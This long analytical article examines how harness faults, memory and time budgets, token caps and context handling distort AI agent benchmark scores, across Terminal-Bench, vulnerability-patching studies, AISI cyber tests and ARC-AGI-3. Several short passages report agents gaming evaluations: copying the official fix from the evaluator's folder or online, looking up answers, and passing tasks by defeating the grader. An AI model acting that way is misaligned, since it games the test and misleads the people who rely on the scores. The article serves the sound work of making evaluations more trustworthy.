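Faults can also arise after the model has written a perfectly good call. Three researchers at Northwestern University, Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, collected 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects, of which 25 were in C or C++, 62 in Go and 25 in Rust. An agent receives a description of the bug and the faulty code. The harness then checks four things about its repair:

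- the project still builds;
- an input that used to trigger the bug no longer crashes the program in any of ten runs;
- the project's existing tests pass;
- the tests that the maintainers added with their own fix also pass.

Some runs with Claude Code and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took tens of minutes longer than the agent's commands could explain. When the researchers ran the same commands by hand in the same container, the commands finished in under a second. The agent's transcript showed nothing unusual. The researchers found the cause in the log of LiteLLM, the program that relayed requests to the models. Before each shell command, Claude Code asked a second, smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, whether the command was safe. LiteLLM had no route to that model, so each request timed out after about 120 seconds, and Claude Code then ran the command anyway.

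At that rate, 30 commands waste an hour. The delay is worst on large projects, where an agent needs many commands, so the model would seem to be bad at large projects. The researchers fixed the delay by changing one setting. None of the 13 benchmarks and datasets they surveyed monitors for hidden calls of this kind.

Another fault caused the harness to reject a correct repair to Fiber, a web framework written in Go. The agent fixed the bug and extended an existing test to cover it, which is good practice. The maintainers had rewritten the same test. When the harness tried to add their version, the two sets of edits conflicted, the command failed and the harness marked the repair as wrong without running the maintainers' tests. Le and colleagues now restore the original test files before adding the maintainers' tests.

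They found such clashes in about 32% of cases in one complete run, making them the most common of the incidental faults they studied. A clash lowers the score only if the repair was correct. In a separate experiment, Sonnet 4.5 passed the maintainers' tests on 48% of the bugs. If clashes were equally common among correct and incorrect repairs, they would therefore lower its score by about 15 points.

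Le and colleagues ran all the bugs twice with Claude Sonnet 4.0 in the open-source scaffold OpenCode, once with the commands for building and testing each project and once without. In the study's most quoted result, the share of C and C++ bugs where the crash stopped rose from 72% to 92% with the commands. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* presents this as a 20-point rise in the success rate, but the share that passed the maintainers' tests rose only from 28% to 36%.

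With 25 bugs, 20 points means five more crashes stopped, and 8 points means two more repairs that passed the maintainers' tests. Even if no bug went the other way, five changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in 16. The researchers' explanation is plausible, since C and C++ projects build in many different ways while Go and Rust projects mostly use standard commands. The share of crashes stopped fell from 73% to 69% in Go and rose from 80% to 84% in Rust. But each result comes from a single run, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Leaving the commands out is not necessarily a fault, because working out how to build an unfamiliar project is part of a programmer's job.

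### Answers within reach

Three of the study's five detailed cases raised scores instead of lowering them. With web search switched on, an agent fetched the maintainers' fix within its first four tool calls. An agent with access to the project's history found an earlier fix that contained the same change and copied it almost line by line. In the third case, the researchers recreated an early version of their harness that let the agent read the evaluator's folder, where it found the official fix and reproduced it exactly. The researchers found this permission fault in about 5% of cases, the lowest rate among the incidental faults.

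The choice of grader mattered more than any of these leaks. Many security benchmarks check only whether a repair stops the crash. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped the crash in 90% of cases but passed the maintainers' tests in 61%. For example, PHP's range function, which produces a list of values, crashed when given a number and an empty list. A repair that rejects every unusual combination stops the crash, but it also rejects a number paired with the text "0", which PHP should accept.

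Some repairs that fail the maintainers' tests are good, though. These tests have the same origin as those in SWE-bench, where audits found many that reject correct solutions, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that some of theirs may be too narrow. In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) instead tried further crashing inputs on each repaired program, ran the project's unit tests, and compared the program's output on ordinary inputs with that of a correctly repaired version. Across 11 agents, checking only the original crash had inflated the success rate by a factor of 1.83 on average.

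### What the logs of 1,634 runs contained

The Northwestern researchers traced their stalled commands by comparing logs. The team behind the Princeton leaderboard searched for faults on a larger scale. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* covers 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks. The team used the log-reading tool Docent to look for particular kinds of trouble in 1,634 of these attempts, taken from CORE-Bench, AssistantBench (questions that require web searches) and SciCode (scientific programming). People then checked a sample of the transcripts that Docent had flagged, which catches false alarms but not problems that Docent missed.

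In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent met at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a browser that crashed, a missing file or a code library that would not load. Obstacles therefore caused at most that share of the failures. For an agent that passes 40% of tasks, failures with obstacles would make up 24% of all tasks, so removing the obstacles could raise its score to 64% at most. The true gain would probably be much smaller, because agents often work around obstacles. On SciCode and CORE-Bench, nearly every run had failed tool calls, including the runs that succeeded. Agents that corrected a failed call or a missed instruction were 1.5 to 4 times more likely to succeed.

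The agents' own mistakes were at least as common. In more than 60% of failed tasks on AssistantBench and CORE-Bench, the final answer broke an explicit instruction. Conflicting instructions may explain some of these cases. AssistantBench requires a blank answer when an agent cannot find the information, but the scaffold's instructions were to return an answer and mark the task as unsuccessful. Some models combined the two by explaining why they had no answer, and the grader marked the explanation as wrong.

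The team also found faults outside the agents' transcripts. LiteLLM at first did not support GPT-5's reasoning, and several scaffolds stopped working when OpenAI removed an option from two of its models. Some providers switched to a different model without notice while keeping the same name. The team fixed what it could before publishing scores, but a less careful tester might have recorded these faults as poor performance.

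Reading the logs also led the team to withdraw inflated results. A scaffold supplied with TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, gave agents worked examples that included some of the benchmark's own tasks. The team discovered this only after paying for the runs, and excluded the scaffold from its analysis. On AssistantBench, it found eight cases of an agent looking up the official answer online.

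## Terminal-Bench, where containers crashed and tasks timed out

A well-formed tool call can still fail if the container runs out of memory or the task runs out of time. Researchers have measured both problems on Terminal-Bench, a command-line benchmark whose tasks include compiling a large program and configuring a web server. Stanford University and the Laude Institute led the first release in May 2025. Each of its 80 tasks had its own container, a solution checked by a person and a set of tests. *Terminal-Bench*, by Merrill, Shaw and colleagues, describes the second version, which came out in November 2025 with 89 harder tasks.

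Each task also has a budget of processor cores, memory and time. According to *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the tasks' contributors based these budgets on what they had used themselves, and some budgets were too tight.

### How a brief spike ends a run

Anthropic runs Terminal-Bench 2.0 on Google Kubernetes Engine, a cloud service that manages containers. While calibrating this set-up, its engineers noticed that their scores did not match the official leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks failed because of container errors. Most of these errors were unrelated to the model's ability to solve the task.

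The engineers traced the mismatch to how the two systems enforced the memory budget. Container software reserves a guaranteed allocation of memory for each container and kills the container if it reaches a separate hard limit. Terminal-Bench specified one figure per task, and Anthropic's set-up used it for both settings.

Suppose a task's memory budget is 2 gigabytes, and the agent's work needs 1.6 gigabytes most of the time but 2.1 for a second while a package unpacks. If the guarantee and the hard limit are both 2 gigabytes, the software kills the container during that second, ending the run. With a guarantee of 2 gigabytes and a hard limit of 6, the container survives the spike. The provider that hosts the official leaderboard's containers let them temporarily exceed their allocation, so the same written budget was less strict there.

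### Six settings for the same model

Anthropic measured the effect by running Terminal-Bench 2.0 at six resource settings, from strict enforcement of each task's specified resources (1x) to no cap, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks throughout.

| Setting | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x, strict | 5.8% | |
| 3x | 2.1% | No significant change (p = 0.40) |
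| Uncapped | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Errors fell between 1x and 3x, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance less than 0.1% of the time if the setting had no effect (p < 0.001). The success rate, however, changed only within the noise. Anthropic's explanation is that most of the runs that crashed at 1x would have failed anyway. In the runs it looked at, the agent explored, hit the memory limit and crashed without having been on the way to a correct solution.

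The totals alone do not prove this. The success rate rose by 6 points overall, and almost 4 of those points came above 3x, which leaves about 2 for the step from 1x to 3x. If the model passed about 60% of tasks and the crashed runs had been typical, the formula S = p(1 − b)(1 − e) would predict a gain of 2.4 points for that step. The experiment was too small to distinguish a gain of 2.4 points from no gain. Anthropic's explanation therefore depends on its reading of the runs, and it did not publish a count of how many crashed runs would have failed anyway.

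Going from a 3x cap to no cap cut errors by another 1.6 points and raised scores by almost 4 points. Even if every run that no longer crashed had passed, those runs would account for less than half of the gain. The rest must come from runs that had not crashed at 3x. Anthropic found that agents with plenty of memory could install large packages, start resource-heavy processes and run heavy test suites, which made tasks such as rstan-to-pystan and compile-compcert easier.

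Removing crashes does not necessarily raise the estimate of what a model can do. Up to 3x, the extra memory mostly made the test more reliable. Beyond that, it changed the test, because a task with unlimited memory is easier than the one its author wrote. Much of the 6-point gain came from removing a constraint, so the gain overstates how much ability the strict set-up had hidden.

Anthropic found an effect in the same direction, but of a different size, with other Claude models. It did not rigorously test other companies' models. It also varied memory on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each. Scores rose steadily with memory, but were only 1.54 points higher at 5x than at 1x. Anthropic had expected a smaller effect because SWE-bench tasks need less memory.

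### When the limit picks the winner

The task bn-fit-modify requires the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables influence one another. Some AI models begin by installing pandas, networkx, scikit-learn and the other usual data science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container crashes during the installation, before the agent has written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, and the same limit does not affect them.

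A comparison of two such models under the tight limit would favour the one that avoids large packages, even if both understand Bayesian networks equally well. The difference would disappear under a generous limit. If a leaderboard omits the limit, readers can't tell whether it ranked the models by statistical skill or by how they tend to install software.

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks publish the guaranteed memory and the hard limit for every task, and set the limit so that scores at the two settings differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, that gives a limit of about three times the guaranteed amount. But noise is larger with fewer runs, so in a small enough experiment even a limit that makes the tasks much easier would pass. Anthropic also advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the competitors used the same, documented set-up.

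### The repairs in version 2.1

Terminal-Bench 2.0 had several faults, including memory problems. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, published a corrected version early in 2026. It changed the containers of all 89 tasks so that they worked with Claude Code, which had crashed in some of them because they lacked a small package, procps. In caffe-cifar-10, the container exposed so many processor cores that the software started too many parallel jobs and ran out of memory. According to Buchanan and colleagues, Z.ai reported that these changes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

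In May 2026, the Terminal-Bench team released version 2.1, which repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. Buchanan and colleagues, who led the work, found that the instructions and tests disagreed in 16 of these tasks. In query-optimize, for example, the instructions asked for a PostgreSQL query, but the tests expected the output of Spark SQL, a different database system. Twelve tasks had broken since release because outside software or web content had changed, and 8 had an unsuitable environment or too small a budget. Some tasks had more than one fault.

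Z.ai had already corrected 11 tasks whose instructions and tests disagreed, mainly by adding the tests' requirements to the instructions. Version 2.1 more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution. Buchanan and colleagues argue that telling an agent what the grader checks gives away part of the answer, while accepting any correct solution keeps the task as hard as its author intended. They set budgets to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the grader needed.

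They then ran 19 combinations of model and scaffold on both versions. Most scores rose. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained the most, 12.1 points, and climbed three places. The two weakest agents, both below 40%, scored lower, probably because 19 of the 28 repaired tasks were hard, and weak agents seldom solve hard tasks even when the tasks work. The ranking changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean the same order, though some close competitors changed places.

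According to the published pass rates for each task, the average across all agents on the 28 repaired tasks rose from about 35% to 48%, which adds roughly 4 points to the score on the whole benchmark. Five tasks account for more than 3 of those points. The pass rate on one of them, polyglot-c-py, rose from 5% to 80% after a change to its tests alone, because the old tests had been rejecting agents' valid solutions.

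Repairs that only added memory raised pass rates far less. Agents' pass rate rose from 15.0% to 18.3% on gpt2-codegolf and from 8.3% to 10.0% on torch-pipeline-parallelism. Two tasks are limited evidence, but the small gains fit Anthropic's view that many runs that hit a memory limit would have failed anyway.

Pass rates fell on ten of the repaired tasks. The largest drop, from 53.3% to 36.7%, was on overfull-hbox, a typesetting task. Before the repair, a fault in the environment left the grader with nothing to compare answers against, so it accepted wrong ones. Most of the other drops are small enough to be due to chance.

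AI agents did much of the searching for faults, and the maintainers reviewed their findings. The published accuracy figures imply that the agents flagged about 35 tasks, including 20 of the 28 on the final repair list. The maintainers found the other eight through user reports and their own review.

### Too little time

Time limits had caused a dispute before anyone studied memory. In September 2025, OpenBlock Labs submitted a score for its agent OB-1 that would have taken first place. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) explains that the company had given every task 30 minutes, although most had a limit of 5 minutes. This lengthened the limit on 75 of the 80 tasks, shortened it on 3 and left 2 unchanged. The maintainers removed the score, OpenBlock Labs reran the agent with the correct limits, and it still came first.

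Buchanan and colleagues later found that, on version 2.1 with its standard limits, more than half of all failed attempts had run out of time. The share ranged from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI to 68% with Claude Code. Timed-out attempts can still pass because the harness grades whatever the agent has left behind, and 11.8% of them did. These figures exclude roughly 27% of the original attempts, which ended in crashes, login failures and other infrastructure errors. If those errors were more common on long or heavy tasks, the remaining attempts would give too favourable a picture.

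The researchers then gave some agents up to 32 times the standard time limit. Under the standard limit, GPT-5.4 had scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own simple scaffold. The extra time closed that gap and cut GPT-5.4 mini's from 30 points to 5. The model could therefore solve most of the same tasks in either scaffold but was slower in Terminus-2. On CORE-Bench, by contrast, the time limit alone is unlikely to explain the scaffold gap for Claude Opus 4.5, because CORE-Agent had five hours per task.

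Every agent still failed some tasks at the largest time budget, even though few timeouts remained except among small models. The extra time also moved GLM 5.1 ahead of GPT-5.4. GLM 5.1 solved eight more tasks on version 2.1 than on 2.0, while GPT-5.4's total barely changed.

Slowness can come from the company hosting the model as well as from the model itself. Anthropic has seen pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because its service responds more slowly when busy, but the company has not formally measured the effect. A developer can reserve hardware for its own tests, but outside testers usually cannot.

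Some testers deliberately include speed in the score. Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index* describes a benchmark of 82 hard tasks selected from 29 existing benchmarks. The team first ran each task with a 24-hour limit, then set the final limit at 1.2 to 1.5 times the fastest model's running time, or at three hours if every model had failed. It chose these limits because it believes users want an agent that solves problems quickly. Under them, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 timed out on about 11% of tasks, while open-weight models timed out on 31% to 46%. The open-weight models took no more steps than the others, but each step took longer. A low score under these limits may fairly reflect how well a model serves a customer, but it is a poor guide to what the model could solve overnight.

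### From version 3.0 to version 4.0

Terminal-Bench released version 3.0 in July 2026 with 74 new tasks from a wider range of work, including music scores, engineering drawings and business decisions. The best score at launch was 34.4%. Tests on the full set then showed that some tasks were failing because the budget was too small for the work. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), an article by Justin Bauer, one of the benchmark's senior reviewers, calls this a calibration fault in the whole benchmark that a reviewer looking at single tasks would not see.

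Version 4.0 followed in August. Terminal-Bench followed Anthropic's method of first running the tasks with ample resources and then choosing a budget that does not affect the scores. It gave every task eight hours, and it reports that the strongest models now rarely or never run out of time. It also repaired 19 tasks and removed 8:

- two that every current model solved in all five attempts;
- two that models refused to do;
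- two whose solutions had become public;
- two with quality or compatibility problems that nobody had resolved.

Most of the remaining errors are refusals and replies that exceed the limit on output length. Claude Sonnet 5 had the most trouble with that limit. It used 21.6 billion tokens on the whole benchmark, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and it still sometimes ran out of time. The maintainers say a setting that allows 128,000 output tokens might have helped, but they had not switched it on. Sonnet 5's score may therefore still be somewhat too low.

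The leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lets readers compare models that ran on both versions with the same scaffold. Snorkel AI, which sells training and test data, helps fund the benchmark.

| Model | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 33.8% | 44.5% | +10.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.3% | 17.3% | +3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.4% | 37.3% | +2.9 |
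| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.1% | 23.6% | +2.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20.8% | 21.5% | +0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 14.6% | 12.4% | −2.2 |

Most of these changes are within the margins of about 3 to 4 points that Snorkel AI gives for variation between runs. The exception is Fable 5, which was level with GPT-5.6 Sol on version 3.0 but led it by 7 points on version 4.0, so the revision changed the conclusion about how the two models compare.

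Removing eight tasks cannot explain all of Fable 5's gain. Its 33.8% on version 3.0 corresponds to about 25 tasks, and even if it had failed all eight of the removed ones, 25 out of 66 is only 37.9%. At least 6 points must come from something else, such as repaired tasks, larger budgets or luck. Fable 5 wrote about twice as many tokens as Sol on version 3.0, so it might have needed the extra time more. But Opus 4.8 also writes a lot and takes few actions, and it gained only 2.5 points. The maintainers changed the time, memory and tasks together, so comparing the two sets of scores cannot isolate the effect of each change.

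Version 4.0 is still the latest release on Snorkel AI's leaderboard, which includes models from as late as 29 September 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 64.8%. The best score listed for version 3.0 is 42.7%, by Claude Opus 5, which was not among the models tested at launch. Opus 5 scored 53.9% on version 4.0, a gain about as large as Fable 5's. If Opus 5 ran the same way on both versions, about half of the 22-point rise in the top score came with the revision and the rest came from newer models.

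### What the version numbers mean

The step from 3.0 to 4.0 sounds like a new benchmark, but most of the tasks stayed the same. The maintainers had adopted a rule from software development in which the position of the changed digit shows what a tester has to do:

- **Rerun.** The first digit changes if agents would face something different, such as new instructions, tools, tasks or time limits. Old attempts no longer count, and testers must run the agents again.
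- **Regrade.** The second digit changes if only the grader is different. Testers can keep the old attempts and mark them again.
- **Reuse.** The third digit changes if neither affects the result, for example after a correction to the documentation. Old scores stand.

By this rule, version 2.1 should have been 3.0, because it changed instructions and budgets as well as tests.

Since version 3.0, the harness has copied each agent's finished files out of its container and graded them in a separate one, which makes it harder for an agent to tamper with the grader. The saved files also let the maintainers regrade old attempts with corrected tests, without rerunning the agents. Five of the repairs in version 2.1 changed only the tests, including the one that raised polyglot-c-py from 5% to 80%. If the files had been saved then, regrading could have recovered the passes lost to faulty tests.

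### Tasks that no agent passes

Repairing old tasks does not settle what a low score on a new, difficult benchmark means. If every agent fails a task, the task may be too hard for current agents or impossible. In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) tried to tell the two apart in September. They used the working records behind version 3.0, which cover both accepted and rejected submissions and include 639 tasks with scores and 28,801 runs. On 125 of those tasks, no agent had passed without cheating.

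The researchers used three kinds of control run. The first runs the reference solution, which the grader should accept, and the second submits nothing, which the grader should reject. In the third, an agent tries to pass by any means, including cheating. The researchers put each of the 125 tasks through a series of checks and gave it the first label that applied.

| Label | Rule | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
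| Broken reference solution | The author's own solution fails | 14 |
| Infrastructure-limited | At least half of the failures came from the computing set-up | 8 |
| Passable only by exploit | There is firm evidence that an agent can pass by defeating the grader | 4 |
| Certified unsolved | The reference solution passed every time it ran | 78 |
| Uncertified | The evidence does not settle the matter | 21 |

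The task iron-codex is among the 78. Agents failed it in all 33 attempts, typically after writing about 275,000 tokens, and the reference solution passed. All 18 attempts at pipeline-tied-weights also failed, but each ended in an infrastructure failure before any real work had begun. Both tasks have a pass rate of 0%, but only the iron-codex result is evidence about the agents.

At least 26 of the 125 tasks (21%) were therefore not valid evidence of a limit on agents' ability, and 21 more were in doubt. *Harbor-Index* reports a higher share, about a third of its hardest candidate tasks, though its reviewers also rejected tasks for unclear instructions or unfair tests.

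That difference matters for the 78 certified tasks because the requirements for certification are low. For 53 of them, the reference solution ran only once, so there is little evidence that they work reliably. More importantly, a grader may accept only the reference solution. On version 2.0, no agent passed sam-cell-seg, a task about outlining cells in images. After the maintainers changed its instructions and tests but not its reference solution, agents passed it 53.3% of the time. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues' checks would probably have certified the faulty version as unsolved. The researchers acknowledge this limit and do not claim that the 78 tasks are intrinsically hard. A second solution by someone who has not seen the first would be a stronger check.

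Reviewers had already kept many misleading tasks out of the benchmark. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues used a language model to classify 555 rejected submissions by the main reason for rejection. The largest group was too easy, with an average pass rate of 64%. Submissions with ambiguous instructions averaged 17%, and those that broke or behaved differently from run to run averaged 18%. Keeping only the tasks that agents failed most often would have kept the ambiguous and broken ones along with the hard ones.

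## Token budgets in cyber tests and lost context in ARC-AGI-3

With longer time limits, GPT-5.4 solved most of the same Terminal-Bench tasks in either of two scaffolds. Token budgets and context windows can also lower scores. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has measured how much token budgets lower scores on cybersecurity tasks. The effect of lost context is clearest on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with one way of handling old context and 99.9% with another.

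### Why AISI stops its agents at 2.5 million tokens

Most of AISI's cyber tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to find a weakness in a self-contained computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the results as a time horizon, the length of task, measured in human expert time, that a model can complete with an 80% success rate. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes.

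That figure applies to an agent with 2.5 million tokens per task. The model rereads the conversation at every step, and each rereading counts toward the budget. Once a conversation has grown to 100,000 tokens, 2.5 million tokens cover only 25 more steps. AISI calls the limit relatively low.

AISI caps tokens because a fixed budget keeps results comparable as new models come out, and because without a cap recent models pass so many tasks that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The horizon is the task length at which success drops to 80%, and a model that passes nearly everything never drops to that rate within the suite. Even with the cap, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, passed all six of the tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did so on five of the six. When AISI removed the cap, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth on every attempt, so its failures on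 that task were entirely due to the budget.

### What larger budgets revealed

Earlier in 2026, AISI and Irregular, a company that runs its own cyber evaluations, tested how much more agents could do with larger token budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes budgets of up to 50 million tokens. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when they had between 10 and 50 million tokens. Success rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled, and newer models gained more than older ones. A run at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Testing becomes expensive because many tasks are each run several times.

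The horizon also grows with the token budget. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models' 80% horizon is roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours at 50 million. The 14-hour figure is less certain because it is longer than any task AISI tested. The longest task in the suite, as AISI described it in May, takes an expert 12 hours. AISI obtained the figure with a penalised statistical fit, which can give a finite estimate even when nearly every attempt succeeds.

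The same page reports that the number of tokens an agent needs grows almost in proportion to the time a person needs, or somewhat more slowly. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions, so the cap cuts off the longest tasks first. If the budget were the only obstacle, 20 times as many tokens should be enough for tasks at least 20 times as long. The horizon grew only sevenfold, so either other weaknesses stop agents on long tasks or 14 hours is an underestimate.

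A fixed token cap also distorts the speed of progress it was meant to measure. For models released over the past year, AISI's horizon trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. In February, AISI estimated that the horizon at the lower budget doubles every 4.7 months. On a trend 60% steeper, it would double about every 3 months. Comparing models at 2.5 million tokens gives them all the same allowance, but it hides newer models' growing skill at using a larger one.

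AISI sets much higher token limits for its longest tests. It allows 100 million tokens for The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished the test on less than 30 million tokens, so none would have finished with a limit of 2.5 million. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

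### Whether the scores levelled off

The best cyber models' scores mostly had not levelled off at the token budgets tested. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on its simulated networks, covers seven models released up to February 2026 and reports no plateau. AISI's April evaluation found Mythos Preview still improving at 100 million tokens. But *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that the later version of Mythos Preview levelled off on The Last Ones within the same budget, with a high average score that still fell short of full completion. Sonnet 4.5 levelled off too, apparently because the task was beyond it. On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models analysed in that paper were still improving at 50 million tokens.

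McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, also ran six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. They compared the largest budget they allowed with the budgets testers usually publish. The last column below shows the average gain divided by the size of the budget increase, since some budgets grew far more than others.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
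|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | about 9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | about 1 point |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | about 12 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | about 6 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | about 0.1 points |

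McFadyen and colleagues conclude that models gain little on the two software benchmarks from budgets larger than usual. For Terminal-Bench, this holds only because the largest usual budget is already close to the one they tested. All six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, and each proportional increase in budget helped them almost as much as on FrontierMath. However, the Terminal-Bench gain has a wide margin of error, and the study used only 12 FrontierMath problems.

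HealthBench is the clear exception, as every model levelled off there within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program, and little where it gets no useful feedback. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports levelling off more generally, past a certain number of tokens in every release period. AISI also says that METR's results may not show the same continued gains on all software tasks. A tester therefore has to check how a model's score on a benchmark changes with tokens before concluding that a capped score is far too low.

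### What a capped score supports

A score at 2.5 million tokens is good evidence of what the agent achieves with that budget. It is also a lower bound on what the same agent could achieve with more tokens, because a task solved within the smaller budget still counts as solved under a larger one. AISI records how many tokens each attempt had used when it first succeeded, so one set of long runs gives the score at every smaller budget, and that score can't fall as the budget grows.

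The lower bound is less certain where further work can make a correct answer worse. McFadyen and colleagues let agents submit many answers per attempt and counted the best one. When they counted the first or last answer instead, scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models would reach a good answer and then replace it with a worse one.

Some of the gain at high budgets also comes from letting agents submit repeated answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 9.3 points when the agent did not know whether its answers were right, and 25.2 points when the testers told it. Retrying until an answer is confirmed makes the exam easier. This affects capture-the-flag tests less, because finding the flag is itself good evidence of success.

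A score measured under a token cap doesn't show the upper limit of a model's ability. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, enough to cross a threshold in a risk assessment. To conclude that a model lacks an ability, a tester needs to see its success rate stop rising as the token budget grows, for a reason other than a time limit or a cap on steps. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether larger budgets still let a model solve harder tasks.

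Mythos Preview's first version failed another simulated network, Cooling Tower, which centres on industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure was hardly evidence about its ability to attack industrial ones. The later version completed the network in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's simulated networks also have no active defenders, so even a high score on them does not establish a minimum success rate against a well-defended organisation.

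### Learning a game while forgetting it

Agents can use tens of millions of tokens only if something manages their memory, because no context window holds that much. In McFadyen and colleagues' experiments, whenever the conversation passed 130,000 tokens, a scaffold replaced the older part with a summary written by the model. This is called compaction. The alternative, truncation, drops the oldest turns.

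The choice matters a lot on ARC-AGI-3, which the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. An agent plays small turn-based games without instructions and must work out the controls, rules and goal by acting. Each game has several levels. The score, from 0 to 100%, depends on how many levels the agent clears and how many actions it takes compared with people who cleared the same level. Later levels count more. People can solve every game, though OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score only 48%.

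The benchmark's launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), identifies context management as a central challenge. Each screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, or 4,096 in total. ARC Prize's own harness limits the history to 175,000 characters, enough for at most 42 screens at one character per cell, and the agent's replies also take up space. An agent that discovers on its fifth move what a button does may no longer have that move in its history by its sixtieth.

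ARC Prize now runs models in two ways and calls both of them harnesses, although managing context is the scaffold's job. In the Standard harness, the model receives the earlier screens and its own visible replies, but not its private reasoning, the text it produces before answering. When the history grows past the limit, the harness drops the oldest turns. ARC Prize invites the model to keep notes with the instruction "Include any context you want to carry forward in your reply". A note lasts as long as the model keeps copying it into new replies.

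The Provider Adapter harness uses the features each model's developer built for long conversations. It sends the model's private reasoning back with each new request, in a form outsiders cannot read, and compacts old turns instead of dropping them.

### How the second harness came about

ARC Prize at first allowed only a plain set-up with the same instructions for every model. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the foundation wanted to measure the model's general intelligence, not the human intelligence that goes into building a system for a particular task. For example, with a hand-built scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on an environment that the scaffold's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

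With the plain set-up, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, a study of 160 replays. OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. OpenAI investigated in July, and its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low scores to the harness. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time, and it also dropped the model's oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI changed both settings together, so the result does not show how much each one contributed.

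OpenAI had a competitive reason to publish. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with the 30.2% that had just given Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 the record. That comparison is doubtful, because Opus 5 was tested with the plain harness and the leaderboard uses a different, semi-private set of games. OpenAI's comparison of its model with itself does not have that problem.

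### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

On 3 September 2026 ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's results on the semi-private games, which it does not release, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
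| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

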